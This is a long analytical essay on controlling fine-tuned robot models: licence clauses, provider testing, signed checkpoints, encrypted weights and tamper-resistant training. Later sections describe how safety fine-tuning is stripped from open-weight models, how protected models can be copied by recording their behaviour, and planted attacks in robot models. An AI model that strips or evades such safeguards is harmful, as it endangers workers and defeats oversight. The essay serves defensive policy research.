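The later models went to partners. Physical Intelligence (2026) described Weave using π0.6 to fold laundry and Ultra using it to pack online orders. Ultra's robot worked autonomously for 96.4% of a full shift, with people stepping in remotely for the rest. On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a hosted service, the Pi API beta, to applicants from a waitlist. Users upload their recordings, fine-tune the company's latest models on its computers and run the tuned models through its servers.

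The company's stated reasons changed with its method of release. In 2025 it wrote that the robotics community would have to work together on the difficult questions that remained. It hoped that open weights would lead to new uses, larger public datasets and useful feedback. In 2026 it argued that adapting an open model still takes computing power and expertise that many robot firms lack, and that a hosted service lets the company update its models quickly and learn from how people use them.

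Those are good reasons to offer a service, but they don't explain why the weights are unavailable, since a company can provide both, as with Praxis-1's downloadable weights and hosted inference. Money is probably part of the explanation, because it is easier to charge for a hosted model than for a file that anyone can copy. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reported that the company was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion. Partners' data may matter too. Adding Weave's recordings to the original training halved the number of times a person had to step in, and Weave might not want competitors to download the result.

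The Pi API gives Physical Intelligence the access it lacks with openpi. The company receives the recordings, runs the training job, keeps the finished checkpoint on its servers and handles each request from the robot. Google's on-device testers, by contrast, can download their retrained model. If Physical Intelligence found the dim-light defect in a hosted model, it could withdraw that model from every customer the same day.

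That would stop the packing firm's line without warning. A fast update could also disrupt work, because the firm would have to repeat its tests. The robot would also depend on its connection, and Physical Intelligence acknowledges that some early users had trouble with theirs.

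## Acceptable-use clauses and whether they can be enforced

Once a provider has published a model's weights, the licence is its only formal means of controlling what users do with them. Licences that address safety mostly do so by listing forbidden uses, and the best-known are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL).

### How a RAIL works

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) proposed these licences for developers who want to share a model widely without allowing every use of it. Its sample licence adapts the text of Apache 2.0 and adds a list of forbidden uses, such as spreading propaganda or imitating someone's voice to damage their reputation. The restrictions also cover derivatives, so they would apply to a model the packing firm had fine-tuned. A flow-down clause requires anyone who passes on any part of the model to include the whole text.

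The firm promises that neither it nor "any third party subject to Your control" will use the model for a forbidden purpose, but a customer who buys its packing cell is not under its control. The ban therefore applies to that customer only if the enclosed licence binds the customer directly, which is harder to prove than that it binds the firm.

After a breach, the sample licence lets the developer end the licence, disable the software, demand the destruction of every copy, announce the violation on its website for a year and notify everyone affected. The developer can't remotely disable ordinary weights, so that power is of little use. The announcement is the easiest remedy to carry out because it doesn't need a court, though a developer would want to be very sure of its facts.

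### How many models carry such terms

In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) counted 41,700 models with RAIL licences on Hugging Face in January 2024. These made up 24.0% of the models with a stated licence, up from 1% in September 2022. The flow-down clause probably caused some of this growth. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, had a RAIL licence, and everyone who published a fine-tuned copy was supposed to keep that licence.

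The share then fell to 12.1%, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), against 61.5% for open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0. Almost 650,000 models had a licence by then, so about 79,000 were restricted, nearly double the earlier number even though their share had halved. The 2025 paper describes this as growing adoption, but only the number grew. Some developers have also moved away from restrictions. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence.

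Acceptable-use terms differ between licences. In 2024 McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven licences and sorted them into 22 distinct restrictions. All seven licences require the restrictions to travel with the model, and almost all forbid discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Only Llama 2's policy has a general ban on activities that risk death or bodily harm, though the licence for GRID, a robotics platform, forbids the active deployment of weapons. A roboticist the researchers interviewed said that licences for physical machines needed terms about harm to people and property that other licences lacked.

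Few developers choose clauses about death and bodily harm when they can pick their own terms. The RAIL project runs an online tool that assembles a licence from a menu of clauses. People used it to create 308 licences in 14 months, and they selected these clauses least often. McDuff and colleagues think this is because it is hard to imagine how a text generator would injure anyone, and that robotics may change this.

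### Forbidding a purpose or requiring a practice

Nearly all the clauses in the 2024 comparison prohibit a use. A ban on weapons is a purpose condition, because it depends on what the user is trying to do. A practice condition allows the use but requires the user to do something, such as keep a guard model running or repeat a safety test after fine-tuning.

Purpose conditions do little about the risk that fine-tuning creates. The packing firm wants to pack machined parts, which no licence forbids, but the robot becomes more dangerous if fine-tuning on the firm's 150 recordings removes a learned stop. Only a practice condition would require the firm to check whether that had happened.

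A few practice conditions already exist. Llama 2's policy requires users to disclose known dangers, and under NVIDIA's guardrail clause, anyone who weakens a guardrail is expected to replace it. Contractor and colleagues drafted others as examples, including one that would require people to work alongside a text classifier when it handles sarcasm or unfiltered social media posts. They also cite an earlier proposal for robot licences to require privacy-protecting default settings and a kill switch.

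California has gone further and written a practice condition into law. Its AI Transparency Act requires certain providers of generative AI to include a hidden marker that identifies AI-generated content. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) explains that a provider that licenses its system must also require the licensee by contract to preserve the system's ability to add the marker. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The act concerns generated media, so it does not help the packing firm's staff. But a legislature could protect a robot's learned stop in the same way, and the duty to stop using the system would then come from the statute as well as the contract.

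### A sample condition for a robot model

A practice condition for a VLA might read like this:

An acceptable-use clause could set the following terms. Before using a fine-tuned copy of the model on a robot within reach of people, the user must run the hand-in-workspace test published with the model, on that robot, for 200 trials, and the arms must stop in at least 190. The user must repeat the test after any further fine-tuning and after any change of gripper or camera. Whenever the robot is working, the user must run the guard model supplied with the release, or a substitute that passes the same test, and the robot must stop if the guard fails. The user must keep video of every trial for five years, together with a digital fingerprint of the checkpoint, and send both to the provider on request. A user who breaks these terms must take the robot out of service within 24 hours of receiving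 notice, and the licence ends if the user has not complied within 30 days. Anyone who passes on the model must include these terms in a contract with the recipient.

This is much less vague than a duty to test "adequately", or than the licence for JSON, a widely used data format, which requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". Contractor and colleagues point out that most people can convince themselves they are complying with this condition.

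Some uncertainty remains. "Within reach of people" is unclear for a fenced robot whose fence has a gate. The 200 trials also leave a loophole, because the clause does not limit how often the firm may take the test. Suppose its arms really stop 92% of the time, which is below the required 95%. The chance of at least 190 stops in 200 independent trials is then

$$\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{200}{k}(0.08)^k(0.92)^{200-k}\approx 0.07$$

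where $k$ is the number of failures to stop. A firm that repeated the whole test ten times would have about an even chance of passing at least once. A better draft would count every attempt, or require the firm to change something before trying again.

Detecting a breach is harder than defining one. Outsiders can't see that a firm has skipped a test, and they can't easily tell whether its guard model is switched on. The record-keeping duty in term 4 helps because the provider can prove a breach simply by showing that the firm has no test videos. Without that duty, the provider might have to show, a year later, that the arms would have failed the test, which would be hard. The fingerprint, a short code calculated from the checkpoint file, ties the videos to that checkpoint, so the firm can't reuse last year's results for this year's model.

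The remedy is the weakest part. Term 5 requires the firm to take the robot out of service, but if the firm ignores the notice, the robot keeps operating until a court or a safety inspector intervenes. The condition also does not directly help an injured worker, who is not a party to the licence.

### Finding out about a breach

Suppose the packing firm sells a cell under this licence, and the buyer turns off the guard model because it keeps interrupting the line. The provider published its weights openly, so it doesn't know the buyer exists and can't ask for the videos.

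Contractor and colleagues suggest annual audits or periodic usage reports for breaches that are hard to detect. Either would require users to register, which would restore part of the admission process that open release was meant to avoid. Otherwise the provider depends on employees, competitors, journalists and accident reports to learn of breaches. McDuff and colleagues (2025) describe tools for tracking compliance as severely lacking. Code scanners can find a restricted component, but they reveal much less about how someone uses it.

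A long supply chain also makes acceptable-use clauses harder to enforce. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, argues that when companies serve open-weight models through cloud intermediaries, the legal obligations survive in theory but users can no longer see which licence applies. Similarly, the buyer of a packing cell could see two robot arms and a brand name but not the licence for the model that controls them.

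Companies may disclose little about the models inside their products, as two disputes in March 2026 show. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that the coding company Cursor shipped a feature built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 without crediting it, and that Rakuten launched a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the original licence file. Both disputes concerned credit and notices, but a breach of a use restriction would be harder to detect because even correct labelling would not reveal it.

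### Proving which model the robot runs

After hearing a rumour about the buyer's robot, the provider would need to show that the robot runs a copy of the provider's model. This is fairly easy if the provider has the robot's checkpoint. Fine-tuning on 150 recordings usually changes the weights only a little, and LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so comparing the robot's weights with the provider's should show whether the model was copied.

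Without the file, the provider has to identify its model from the robot's behaviour. McDuff and colleagues mention fingerprinting, in which a developer trains a model to give a distinctive response to a secret input, and watermarks in a model's output. Researchers developed these methods mainly for text and images. For a VLA, the secret input might be an odd picture held in front of the camera, and the response a particular twitch of the wrist. The provider would have to get close enough to the robot to show it the picture, and fine-tuning might have erased the response. A built-in twitch would also be unwelcome in a robot that works beside people.

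In practice the provider would probably need a court order to make the buyer hand over the checkpoint, and it would need a legal claim to get one.

### Copyright or contract

A software licence usually gets its force from copyright. The owner can forbid copying, and the licence permits it on certain terms. Anyone who breaks those terms can lose that permission, and any further copying is then an infringement. Copyright also applies to people who never agreed to the licence, which would let the provider pursue the buyer of the packing cell.

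Whether copyright can be used to enforce these clauses for model weights is disputed. Henderson and Lemley think US copyright law probably does not protect weights, for two reasons. First, the US Copyright Office requires a human author with creative control. People choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. Second, weights are functional, more like a procedure than a description of one, and US copyright does not cover procedures.

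Courts protect compiled software even though it is just as unreadable as a file of weights. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two because a compiler translates code that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. They also reject the idea that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, partly because AI companies mostly collect that data from the internet and do not own it. Robot providers are in a slightly better position because many record their own demonstrations. But they would still have to show that the weights resemble the recordings closely enough to count as a copy or adaptation, which looks difficult.

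Providers have a good claim to copyright in the software that runs a model, but this gives them little control over the weights because a user can replace that software.

Even if copyright protects weights, it might not support the sample condition. US courts distinguish limits on the permission to copy from separate promises, and breaking a separate promise is generally only a breach of contract. A duty to test a robot arm with a hand in the workspace has little to do with copying, so a court might well treat it as a promise.

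That leaves contract law. A firm that clicks "I agree" before downloading has probably made a contract, but a contract normally binds only its parties. As Henderson and Lemley note, people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. Someone who downloads a re-uploaded copy of π0.5 may have agreed to nothing. The Gemma terms address this gap by requiring each seller to write the restrictions into its own contract. If the packing firm does so, it would have the clearest claim against a customer who breaks them, but it may not want to sue a customer to protect Google's rules.

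A provider would face another obstacle in the United States, where federal copyright law overrides some contract claims that amount to a private copyright. Courts disagree about how far this goes. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had broken its terms by copying song transcriptions, because the claim was about control over copying. The Seventh Circuit has been much more willing to enforce such terms. Henderson and Lemley expect specific terms that have the least to do with copying to be the most likely to survive. The sample condition is specific and has little to do with copying, which helps it under contract law even though it weakens it under copyright law.

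### What a provider could win

Even if the provider proves that the buyer agreed to the terms and switched off the guard, damages normally compensate the person who sues, and the provider has lost no money. A court order requiring the buyer to run the guard or stop using the model would be more useful, but courts do not grant such orders automatically. Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI companies have any clear remedy.

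Cost can also deter enforcement. Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that an independent developer would struggle to enforce a licence against a large corporation, and suggest public lists of violations and free legal help. A university laboratory that releases a VLA would face the same difficulty. Google or NVIDIA could afford the lawyers, but might have little reason to sue an integrator over a breach that had cost them nothing.

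### Enforcement so far

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms, even though many people had used open image generators to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which the usual terms prohibit. In May 2025 McDuff and colleagues still described such clauses as untested in court.

The closest a publisher of weights has come to enforcement was in 2023, when Meta sent takedown requests to unofficial sites hosting its first Llama model. Meta eventually gave up as copies spread and recipients contested the requests. The requests concerned who could distribute the file, not how people used it.

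Public authorities and model hosts have acted against harmful use without enforcing open-model licences. In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make non-consensual sexual images. The suit relied on the law rather than the licences, so the licences' terms and validity did not matter. OpenAI banned a developer who had used one of its models to imitate a presidential candidate, and it did not need to go to court because it hosts its models.

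The clauses can be useful even without lawsuits. Contractor and colleagues argue that companies often enforce licence terms on themselves, because their lawyers review software licences and want to avoid litigation. This should work better for robots than for image generators, because an integrator selling packing cells is easy to identify and has customers who ask questions, unlike an anonymous person making fake images at home. The sample condition might therefore persuade a cautious firm to run 200 trials even if no court would have forced it to.

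Henderson and Lemley warn that broad bans on circumventing safeguards can discourage good-faith safety research without stopping people who intend harm. A robot licence could avoid discouraging this research by exempting laboratory tests.

### What a robot seller can do

Boston Dynamics has more ways to enforce its terms than a publisher of weights does. In 2020 it began selling Spot, its four-legged robot, online for just under $75,000. Buyers had to agree not to arm it or intentionally use it as a weapon, according to CBS News' *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale For $75,000*. The terms also included a warning that Spot was not certified safe for home use or intended for use near children.

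Boston Dynamics turned down somebody who wanted Spot for a haunted house, because that would have presented the robot in a negative light. In an interview reported by FAD Magazine (2020), Michael Perry, then a vice president, said that the company could also void the warranty of a buyer who broke the conditions, refuse to repair the robot and decline to renew its software licence. Without a renewal, the robot would eventually stop working.

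The art group MSCHF tested this in February 2021, when it bought a Spot, mounted a paintball gun on it and let members of the public steer it through a gallery over the internet. Boston Dynamics publicly condemned the project beforehand and said that any violation of its terms would void the warranty and end updates and repairs. MSCHF had publicised its plan, so the company did not have to discover the breach or work out whose robot was involved. The threat of losing repairs still did not stop a group that needed the robot for a single performance. It would be far more effective against the packing firm, which needs its arms to work every day for years.

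In 2022 Boston Dynamics led a group of six robot makers that pledged not to weaponise their robots or the software that enables their use. Boston Dynamics' *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* explains that a few people had been adding improvised weapons to commercially available robots. The pledge covers only the makers' own conduct. Boston Dynamics binds its customers through its terms of sale, which ban using its products as weapons or to harm or intimidate any person or animal.

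Leasing gives the company a further advantage because it still owns the robot. But the warranty exclusion in Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) is narrower than Perry's description. It removes cover only for defects caused by a prohibited use. If a customer armed a leased Spot and a leg motor then failed for an unrelated reason, this exclusion would not apply.

A publisher of weights has none of this leverage. It may not know its users, its model needs no spare parts, and a local copy keeps working without a renewal. Spot's terms also show that hardware leverage is best suited to violations that can be seen in a photograph, such as a gun on a robot's back. To enforce a condition on users' practices, such as retesting, even Boston Dynamics would need test records or access to the robot's software.

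### Whether a restricted licence is still open

Many open-source developers object to use restrictions in principle. The Open Source Definition does not allow a licence to discriminate against any field of work, and the free-software tradition includes the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Even a ban on use in weapons breaks both rules. The Open Source Initiative's separate definition of open-source AI keeps those freedoms and adds requirements for releasing code, weights and, where possible, training data. McDuff and colleagues note that very few models meet this definition, and that most models under MIT or Apache 2.0 do not.

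GPL version 3, a common open-source licence, does not let people add further restrictions when they pass software on, so a developer cannot put RAIL terms on code that came with that licence. Apache 2.0 does allow it. Each new set of restrictions also adds to a company's legal review, which may be reason enough for an integrator to choose another model.

RAIL's drafters largely accept the point about definitions. They use the name RAIL to distinguish these licences from open-source ones, and call some of them "OpenRAIL" because they allow free use, modification and sharing apart from the listed restrictions. Their main reply is that developers who cannot restrict a release may realistically release nothing. In 2024 McDuff and colleagues described researchers who could not afford a custom legal agreement and had to choose between publishing without limits and not publishing. The paper presents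 use restrictions as an option for such developers, without arguing that every licence should have them.

This reply is convincing for a laboratory that would otherwise keep its robot model private. It is less convincing for a company that would have published the weights anyway, because the restrictions then reduce openness in return for a promise that may be unenforceable. The objection also applies to a practice condition. The sample condition lets the packing firm use the model for any purpose, but it limits the freedom to run and share modified versions, and fine-tuning a robot model always produces a modified version.

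## Checking the data and the retrained model before release

A licence condition relies on the packing firm to test its own robot honestly. A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself receives the 150 recordings, produces the checkpoint and can refuse to hand it over. Google can do this with On-Device, and Physical Intelligence can do it with its hosted service. It is less clear that either company could use this control to approve a robot model, because the established methods for checking data and models were developed for language models.

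### How providers approve tuned language models

OpenAI rejects a training file if too many examples break its usage policies. After training, it tests the model in 13 categories, including violence, harassment and instructions for self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. If the model misses the pass threshold for any category, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the developer which categories to fix.

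Developers cannot fully predict whether their data and retrained model will pass the checks. In the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, OpenAI rejected a developer's file even though its public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another developer retrained on a dataset that had passed before, with the same settings and random seed, and the new model failed. The reply was that OpenAI had since rolled out an update to prevent this. A factory that had scheduled production around a retrained robot would lose money if the file or model were unexpectedly rejected.

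In 2025 Microsoft documented two similar checks for the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure. If the training data was harmful, the job failed and the customer was not charged. Microsoft also evaluated the finished model before making it available for deployment.

Google keeps tuned Gemini models on its own servers. Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning* explains that each checkpoint gets an endpoint, an address that the customer's software calls. The customer can compare checkpoints and choose a default, but the documented steps do not include downloading one. The customer can also choose to have each checkpoint evaluated automatically and decides what to measure. The guide's example measures fluency, so this evaluation checks quality and does not serve as a safety approval.

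When Google tunes an open model as a service, the finished files go to the customer's own cloud storage, according to *From research to production*, a post on Google's developer forum. On-Device testers can also download the tuned model. Any approval has to come before the download, whereas Google could still withdraw a hosted Gemini model months later.

OpenAI's system is the most detailed of these examples, but the company is closing it. OpenAI stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Tuned copies of GPT-4.1 will stop working when OpenAI shuts down the original on 14 January.

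*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) explains that data screening has limits because a dataset can look harmless and still produce a harmful model.

### What a filter can find in robot recordings

OpenAI's 13 categories all concern what a model writes. The packing firm's recordings contain video, joint readings and a short instruction to pack, so a text filter would flag none of them. Whether a movement is harmful depends on the workplace, since a sweep of the arm that is safe over an empty bench is dangerous where a colleague is standing. The main problem with the firm's data is what it leaves out, so a filter that searches for bad examples would pass all 150 recordings.

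Automatic screening already works for the technical quality of robot data. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Foundation to Application*, used it to reduce about 90,000 hours of robot recordings to 50,000 before training LingBot-VLA 2.0, a VLA from the company Robbyant. One of their measures is jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes. For a joint position $x$ recorded at intervals of $\Delta t$, it is approximately

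$$j_t=\frac{x_{t+3}-3x_{t+2}+3x_{t+1}-x_t}{\Delta t^{3}}$$

The team discarded a recording if the robot's jerk (the rate at which its acceleration changes) was too high, which suggests a jolt or a recording fault, or if its speed or acceleration was too far from normal. Each type of robot had separate thresholds. Human annotators then compared the video with a reconstruction of the robot drawn from its joint readings, and removed recordings in which the two did not match.

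A provider could automatically run the numerical checks on a customer's upload. But if the provider had never seen the customer's robot before, it would have no thresholds and would have to estimate them from the same 150 recordings it was checking.

This kind of screening could also delete the most useful safety examples. Wu and colleagues discarded every recording in which the robot was almost motionless more than 95% of the time, and removed stretches labelled "idle". If the packing firm recorded 20 demonstrations of the arms waiting while a hand is in the carton, these filters would discard them as faulty or useless. A provider that wants robots to learn to stop has to let customers mark such recordings as deliberate.

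Checking for what is missing from the data would be more useful. Wu and colleagues used a vision-language model to divide each video into steps and label them. A provider could use a similar model to count the recordings that show a person, a damaged item or an interruption. For the packing firm, all three counts would be zero, and the provider could ask for more recordings or add its own. Chen and colleagues generated their refusal demonstrations automatically, but somebody would still have to supply matching images from the lower camera on the firm's real workstation.

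It is harder to judge whether a demonstration is itself safe. For *LIBERO-Safety*, researchers generated 500 candidate movements for each task in four safety categories, and people screened them for safety before 19,664 went into the training set. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, automated this step in simulation by writing safety requirements as logical formulas. A rule for the packing firm might be

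$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{hand in carton}\rightarrow\neg\,\text{arm moving})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\neg$ means "not". Software turns the formula into a monitor that reads the position of every object at each step and flags the first violation, so neither a person nor a language model has to judge the video. This works because a simulator knows exactly where everything is. With the firm's recordings, the software would have to work out the hand's position from the camera images, and it would sometimes get it wrong.

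### Testing the retrained model

A model fine-tuned on safe demonstrations can still act unsafely. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned several VLAs on demonstrations that their monitor had classified as safe, 40 for each of 200 household tasks. The models improved a great deal, but they still broke a safety rule in 21–42% of the episodes in which they engaged with the task, and training on more of the same demonstrations did not eliminate these violations. Chen and colleagues got much better results from refusal training, probably because declining a task is easier to learn than doing it without spilling, tipping or hitting anything.

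A provider therefore has to test the checkpoint, and it can't rely on success rates alone, because between 6% and 21% of the successful episodes in Peng and colleagues' study included a safety violation.

A low violation rate can also mislead, because a robot that does nothing rarely breaks a rule. Before fine-tuning, π0.5 engaged with the task in 41% of episodes and violated a rule in 54% of those. Afterwards it engaged in 84% and violated a rule in 21% of those. Over all episodes, the violation rate fell only from about 22% to 18%, which hides most of the improvement. On the packing firm's robot, the overall rate could make the retrained model look less safe than the original, because the original probably cannot grasp the parts and would therefore break few rules. A fair comparison counts only the episodes in which the robot engages with the task.

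The test also needs trials that begin partway through a task, since Liu and colleagues found that some models that never started a forbidden task would finish one already under way. It should record physical incidents, such as dropped objects, separately from completed tasks, because a test that counts only successful attacks would miss them. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, with a model containing a planted attack, one training method stopped the attack from ever succeeding, but the robot still had a physical incident in 22.5% of episodes.

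Replaying recorded images shows only how the model responds to a fixed view, so the provider also needs to test it in simulation or at the real workstation. Peng and colleagues ran their tests in simulation and on a physical Franka arm, and the results only partly agreed. Simulation is therefore more useful for rejecting a model than for approving one. The provider has good grounds to withhold the checkpoint if the simulated arm keeps hitting the hand, but even if it never does, the real robot may still fail because of glare on the camera or a worn gripper.

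A provider is unlikely to own the packing firm's grippers, which it would need for hardware tests. It could send an engineer to the firm, supervise the firm's tests by video, or approve only a few standard workstations that it also keeps in its own laboratory. The last option would be the most reliable, but the packing firm would have to buy one of the approved workstations.

### How many trials would approval take?

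In an example test of one hazard, somebody lowers a dummy hand into the carton at a random moment while the robot packs a part. The trial counts as unsafe if an arm touches the hand. Each trial takes two minutes, including resetting the bench.

If the true chance of contact is $p$, the chance of no contact in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

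$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without contact | 95% upper bound on contact rate | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 40 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 hours |

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) puts the bound for 20 perfect trials slightly higher, at 16.8%, because it uses a stricter two-sided convention.

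If colleagues reach into the carton ten times a shift, a 1% contact rate means the arm touches somebody about once every ten shifts. At 0.1%, it happens about once every hundred shifts. Ten hours of testing therefore supports only a fairly weak claim, and the firm would still need a safety controller that limits the arm's force.

A zero-contact rule would also reject good models. A robot with a true contact rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of touching the hand at least once in 300 trials.

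Adapting a model is much faster than testing it. Google DeepMind advertises "just a few hours of training" for On-Device 2 on a new robot, and the packing firm's recordings took about 100 minutes of robot time. The 300-trial test takes six times as long as those recordings, and the 3,000-trial test takes sixty times as long. The larger set of 449 demonstrations behind the benchmark *PhAIL* (2026) took about 13 hours of robot operation, a little more than the 300-trial test and far less than the 3,000-trial one. The firm would also have to repeat the test after each round of fine-tuning.

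A provider might settle for showing that fine-tuning had not made the model worse. Suppose the original touches the hand in 1% of trials and the retrained version in 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the provider needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[0.01(0.99)+0.03(0.97)\right]}{(0.03-0.01)^2}\approx 765$$

trials of each version. This takes about 25 hours per version, or 51 hours for both, and the test would still miss a tripling of the contact rate one time in five. The provider could reuse the original model's results for later checkpoints, but only if the robot and the workstation stayed the same.

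Robot researchers normally run far fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gives a typical range of 10 to 60. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a leading protocol with 50 hardware trials for each task, model and condition. The survey also calculates that 57 matched pairs, in which both models face the same starting situation, can detect a difference of 20 percentage points in success rate. These sample sizes are adequate for testing whether a new model packs better, but too small to detect a rise in contacts from 1% to 3%.

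### Can the provider save trials?

The formulas above assume independent trials, and real trials often are not independent. If the camera was slightly loose on Tuesday morning, every trial that morning has the same fault. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, warns that jobs within one run depend on the state in which earlier jobs left the workspace, so treating them as independent underestimates the uncertainty. A common rough correction is

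$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of trials in each session and $\rho$ is the correlation between trials in the same session. If the provider runs 300 trials in ten sessions of 30 and $\rho$ is only 0.1, they are worth about 77 independent trials. The upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 4%.

Variety in the test conditions also matters. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of trials with each one. By the same logic, 300 trials with one bare dummy hand in good light reveal little about a gloved hand in shadow.

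A sequential test checks the evidence after every trial, so it can stop early and save some time. *Physical AI* cites one that cut the number of trials needed to compare two models by up to 32%. In the dummy-hand test, stopping early mostly saves time on bad models. A model that touches the hand 5% of the time will fail after 20 trials on average, but a good model still has to complete all 300.

The larger hope is to replace robot time with simulation, which can run thousands of trials overnight. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses the statistical side of this, which is how to obtain a trustworthy interval when real trials are scarce and the simulator is inaccurate. In a simple version, the provider runs $N$ simulated trials and repeats $n$ trials both in simulation and on the robot:

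$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde S_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i-S_i\right)$$

Here $\tilde S_j$ and $S_i$ are simulated outcomes, $Y_i$ is the real outcome of the paired trial, and each is 1 for a contact and 0 otherwise. The second term corrects the simulator's average error. This can work well for common outcomes, such as completed packings, but much less well for rare ones. Even if simulation and reality agree in all 300 paired trials, the simulator could be missing contacts in up to about 1% of cases. Without further assumptions about the simulator, a million simulated trials cannot lower the bound to 0.1%.

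I think a provider that runs the training job can therefore reject many bad checkpoints with little effort, and for a standard workstation it can certify a contact rate of about 1% in a day or two. It cannot approve every customer's robot to a much stricter standard nearly as fast as it can adapt the models. Language-model providers avoid this problem because their tests need only text and computing power.

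### Signed checkpoints

A provider could use digital signatures to control which models a robot runs, even after the weights have been downloaded. After testing a checkpoint, the provider signs the file's fingerprint with a secret key. The robot's software contains the matching public key and loads a file only if the signature is valid. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so if the packing firm retrains the model, the software rejects the new file until the provider has tested and signed it. Phones and games consoles use the same technique to block unapproved software.

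The signature should cover more than the weights. For example, changing the statistics that openpi uses to rescale joint readings would change how the arms move without altering the model. A careful provider would sign the settings, gripper type and camera position along with the weights, although no signature can prevent the firm from moving the camera later.

The main weakness is that most model providers don't make the robots. If the check runs on the packing firm's computer, an engineer can delete it, so it has to be in the robot's controller, which would accept motor commands only from an approved program. Boston Dynamics could build that into its own robot, Spot. A provider whose model runs on arms from dozens of manufacturers would have to persuade each of them, and their customers might prefer an arm without the restriction.

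Withdrawing approval is also difficult, because an offline robot would not receive notice that the provider had found a fault and cancelled the signature. The provider could give each signature an expiry date, but then a working production line would stop if somebody forgot to renew the signature. Research laboratories, which may train several checkpoints a day, would need a developer mode that turns the check off, and an impatient integrator could leave that mode on permanently.

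### Encrypted weights in secure hardware

Encryption would stop the firm from retraining the model without the provider. The provider sends encrypted weights, and a protected area of the robot's processor decrypts them. Before releasing the key, the provider's server checks a report, signed by the processor, that identifies the software running on it. The firm can run the model but cannot read or change the weights.

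This would suit Google's programme, since testers already request their training jobs from Google. Google could deliver the retrained checkpoint encrypted, and the robot would still work offline once it had the key. Every further round of fine-tuning would have to go through Google, which could screen the data and test the result.

The protection depends on hardware that belongs to the firm, so somebody with enough skill and unlimited physical access may be able to extract the key. An ordinary packing company has little reason to try. The firm could also get around the protection without the key, by recording the protected model at work for a few weeks and training an open model to copy it.

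### Weights that resist retraining

The remaining approach builds the safeguard into the weights, so that it survives any changes the recipient makes. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is attractive for open models because a provider can enforce other defences, such as mixing in safety examples during fine-tuning or repairing the model afterwards, only if it controls the training. If users download the weights, the provider has to strengthen the model before release.

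The results for language models are discouraging. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defences, against nine ways of removing safeguards. They scored compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1 and tried 40 training configurations for each attack on each model. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74 while reducing performance on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. They also cite a review which found that developers often report that such defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers found that the best withstood several hundred.

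A defence that fails against a determined attacker might still work after the packing firm fine-tunes the model on 150 harmless recordings. But it might also fail, because fine-tuning a VLA commonly takes thousands of steps and the firm needs the model to change.

Another method is to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data before the model learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the data used to train language models from scratch and found that the resulting safeguards resisted tampering better. They quote earlier research explaining that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model keeps, so a little further training brings those abilities back. Further training can't bring back an ability that filtering kept the model from learning.

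Filtering is difficult to apply to robots. A language model can do useful work without knowing how to make a pathogen, but a packing robot must be able to grasp and place objects. It uses the same movements for an intact battery and a split one, so there is no separate dangerous skill to leave out. The robot needs the judgment to stop when a battery is split, and filtering cannot add that.

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) proposes weights that work as released but gain much less from unauthorised fine-tuning. During the original training, the provider concentrates the learning in a secret subset of the weights, called a mask, then publishes all the weights without revealing the mask. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the trained and untrained parts together, which works poorly. A user with the mask can fine-tune only that subset, which often gives better results but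 removes only some of the handicap.

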